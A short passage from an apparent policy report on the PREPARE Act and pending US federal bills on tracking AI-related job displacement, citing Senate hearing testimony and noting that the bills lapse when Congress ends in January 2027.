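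The PREPARE Act has bipartisan support but would not itself fund any retraining. At a Senate hearing on it in July, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center suggested linking firms' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). That would help show where AI is displacing workers without relying on the reasons employers announce for job cuts.

All the pending federal bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
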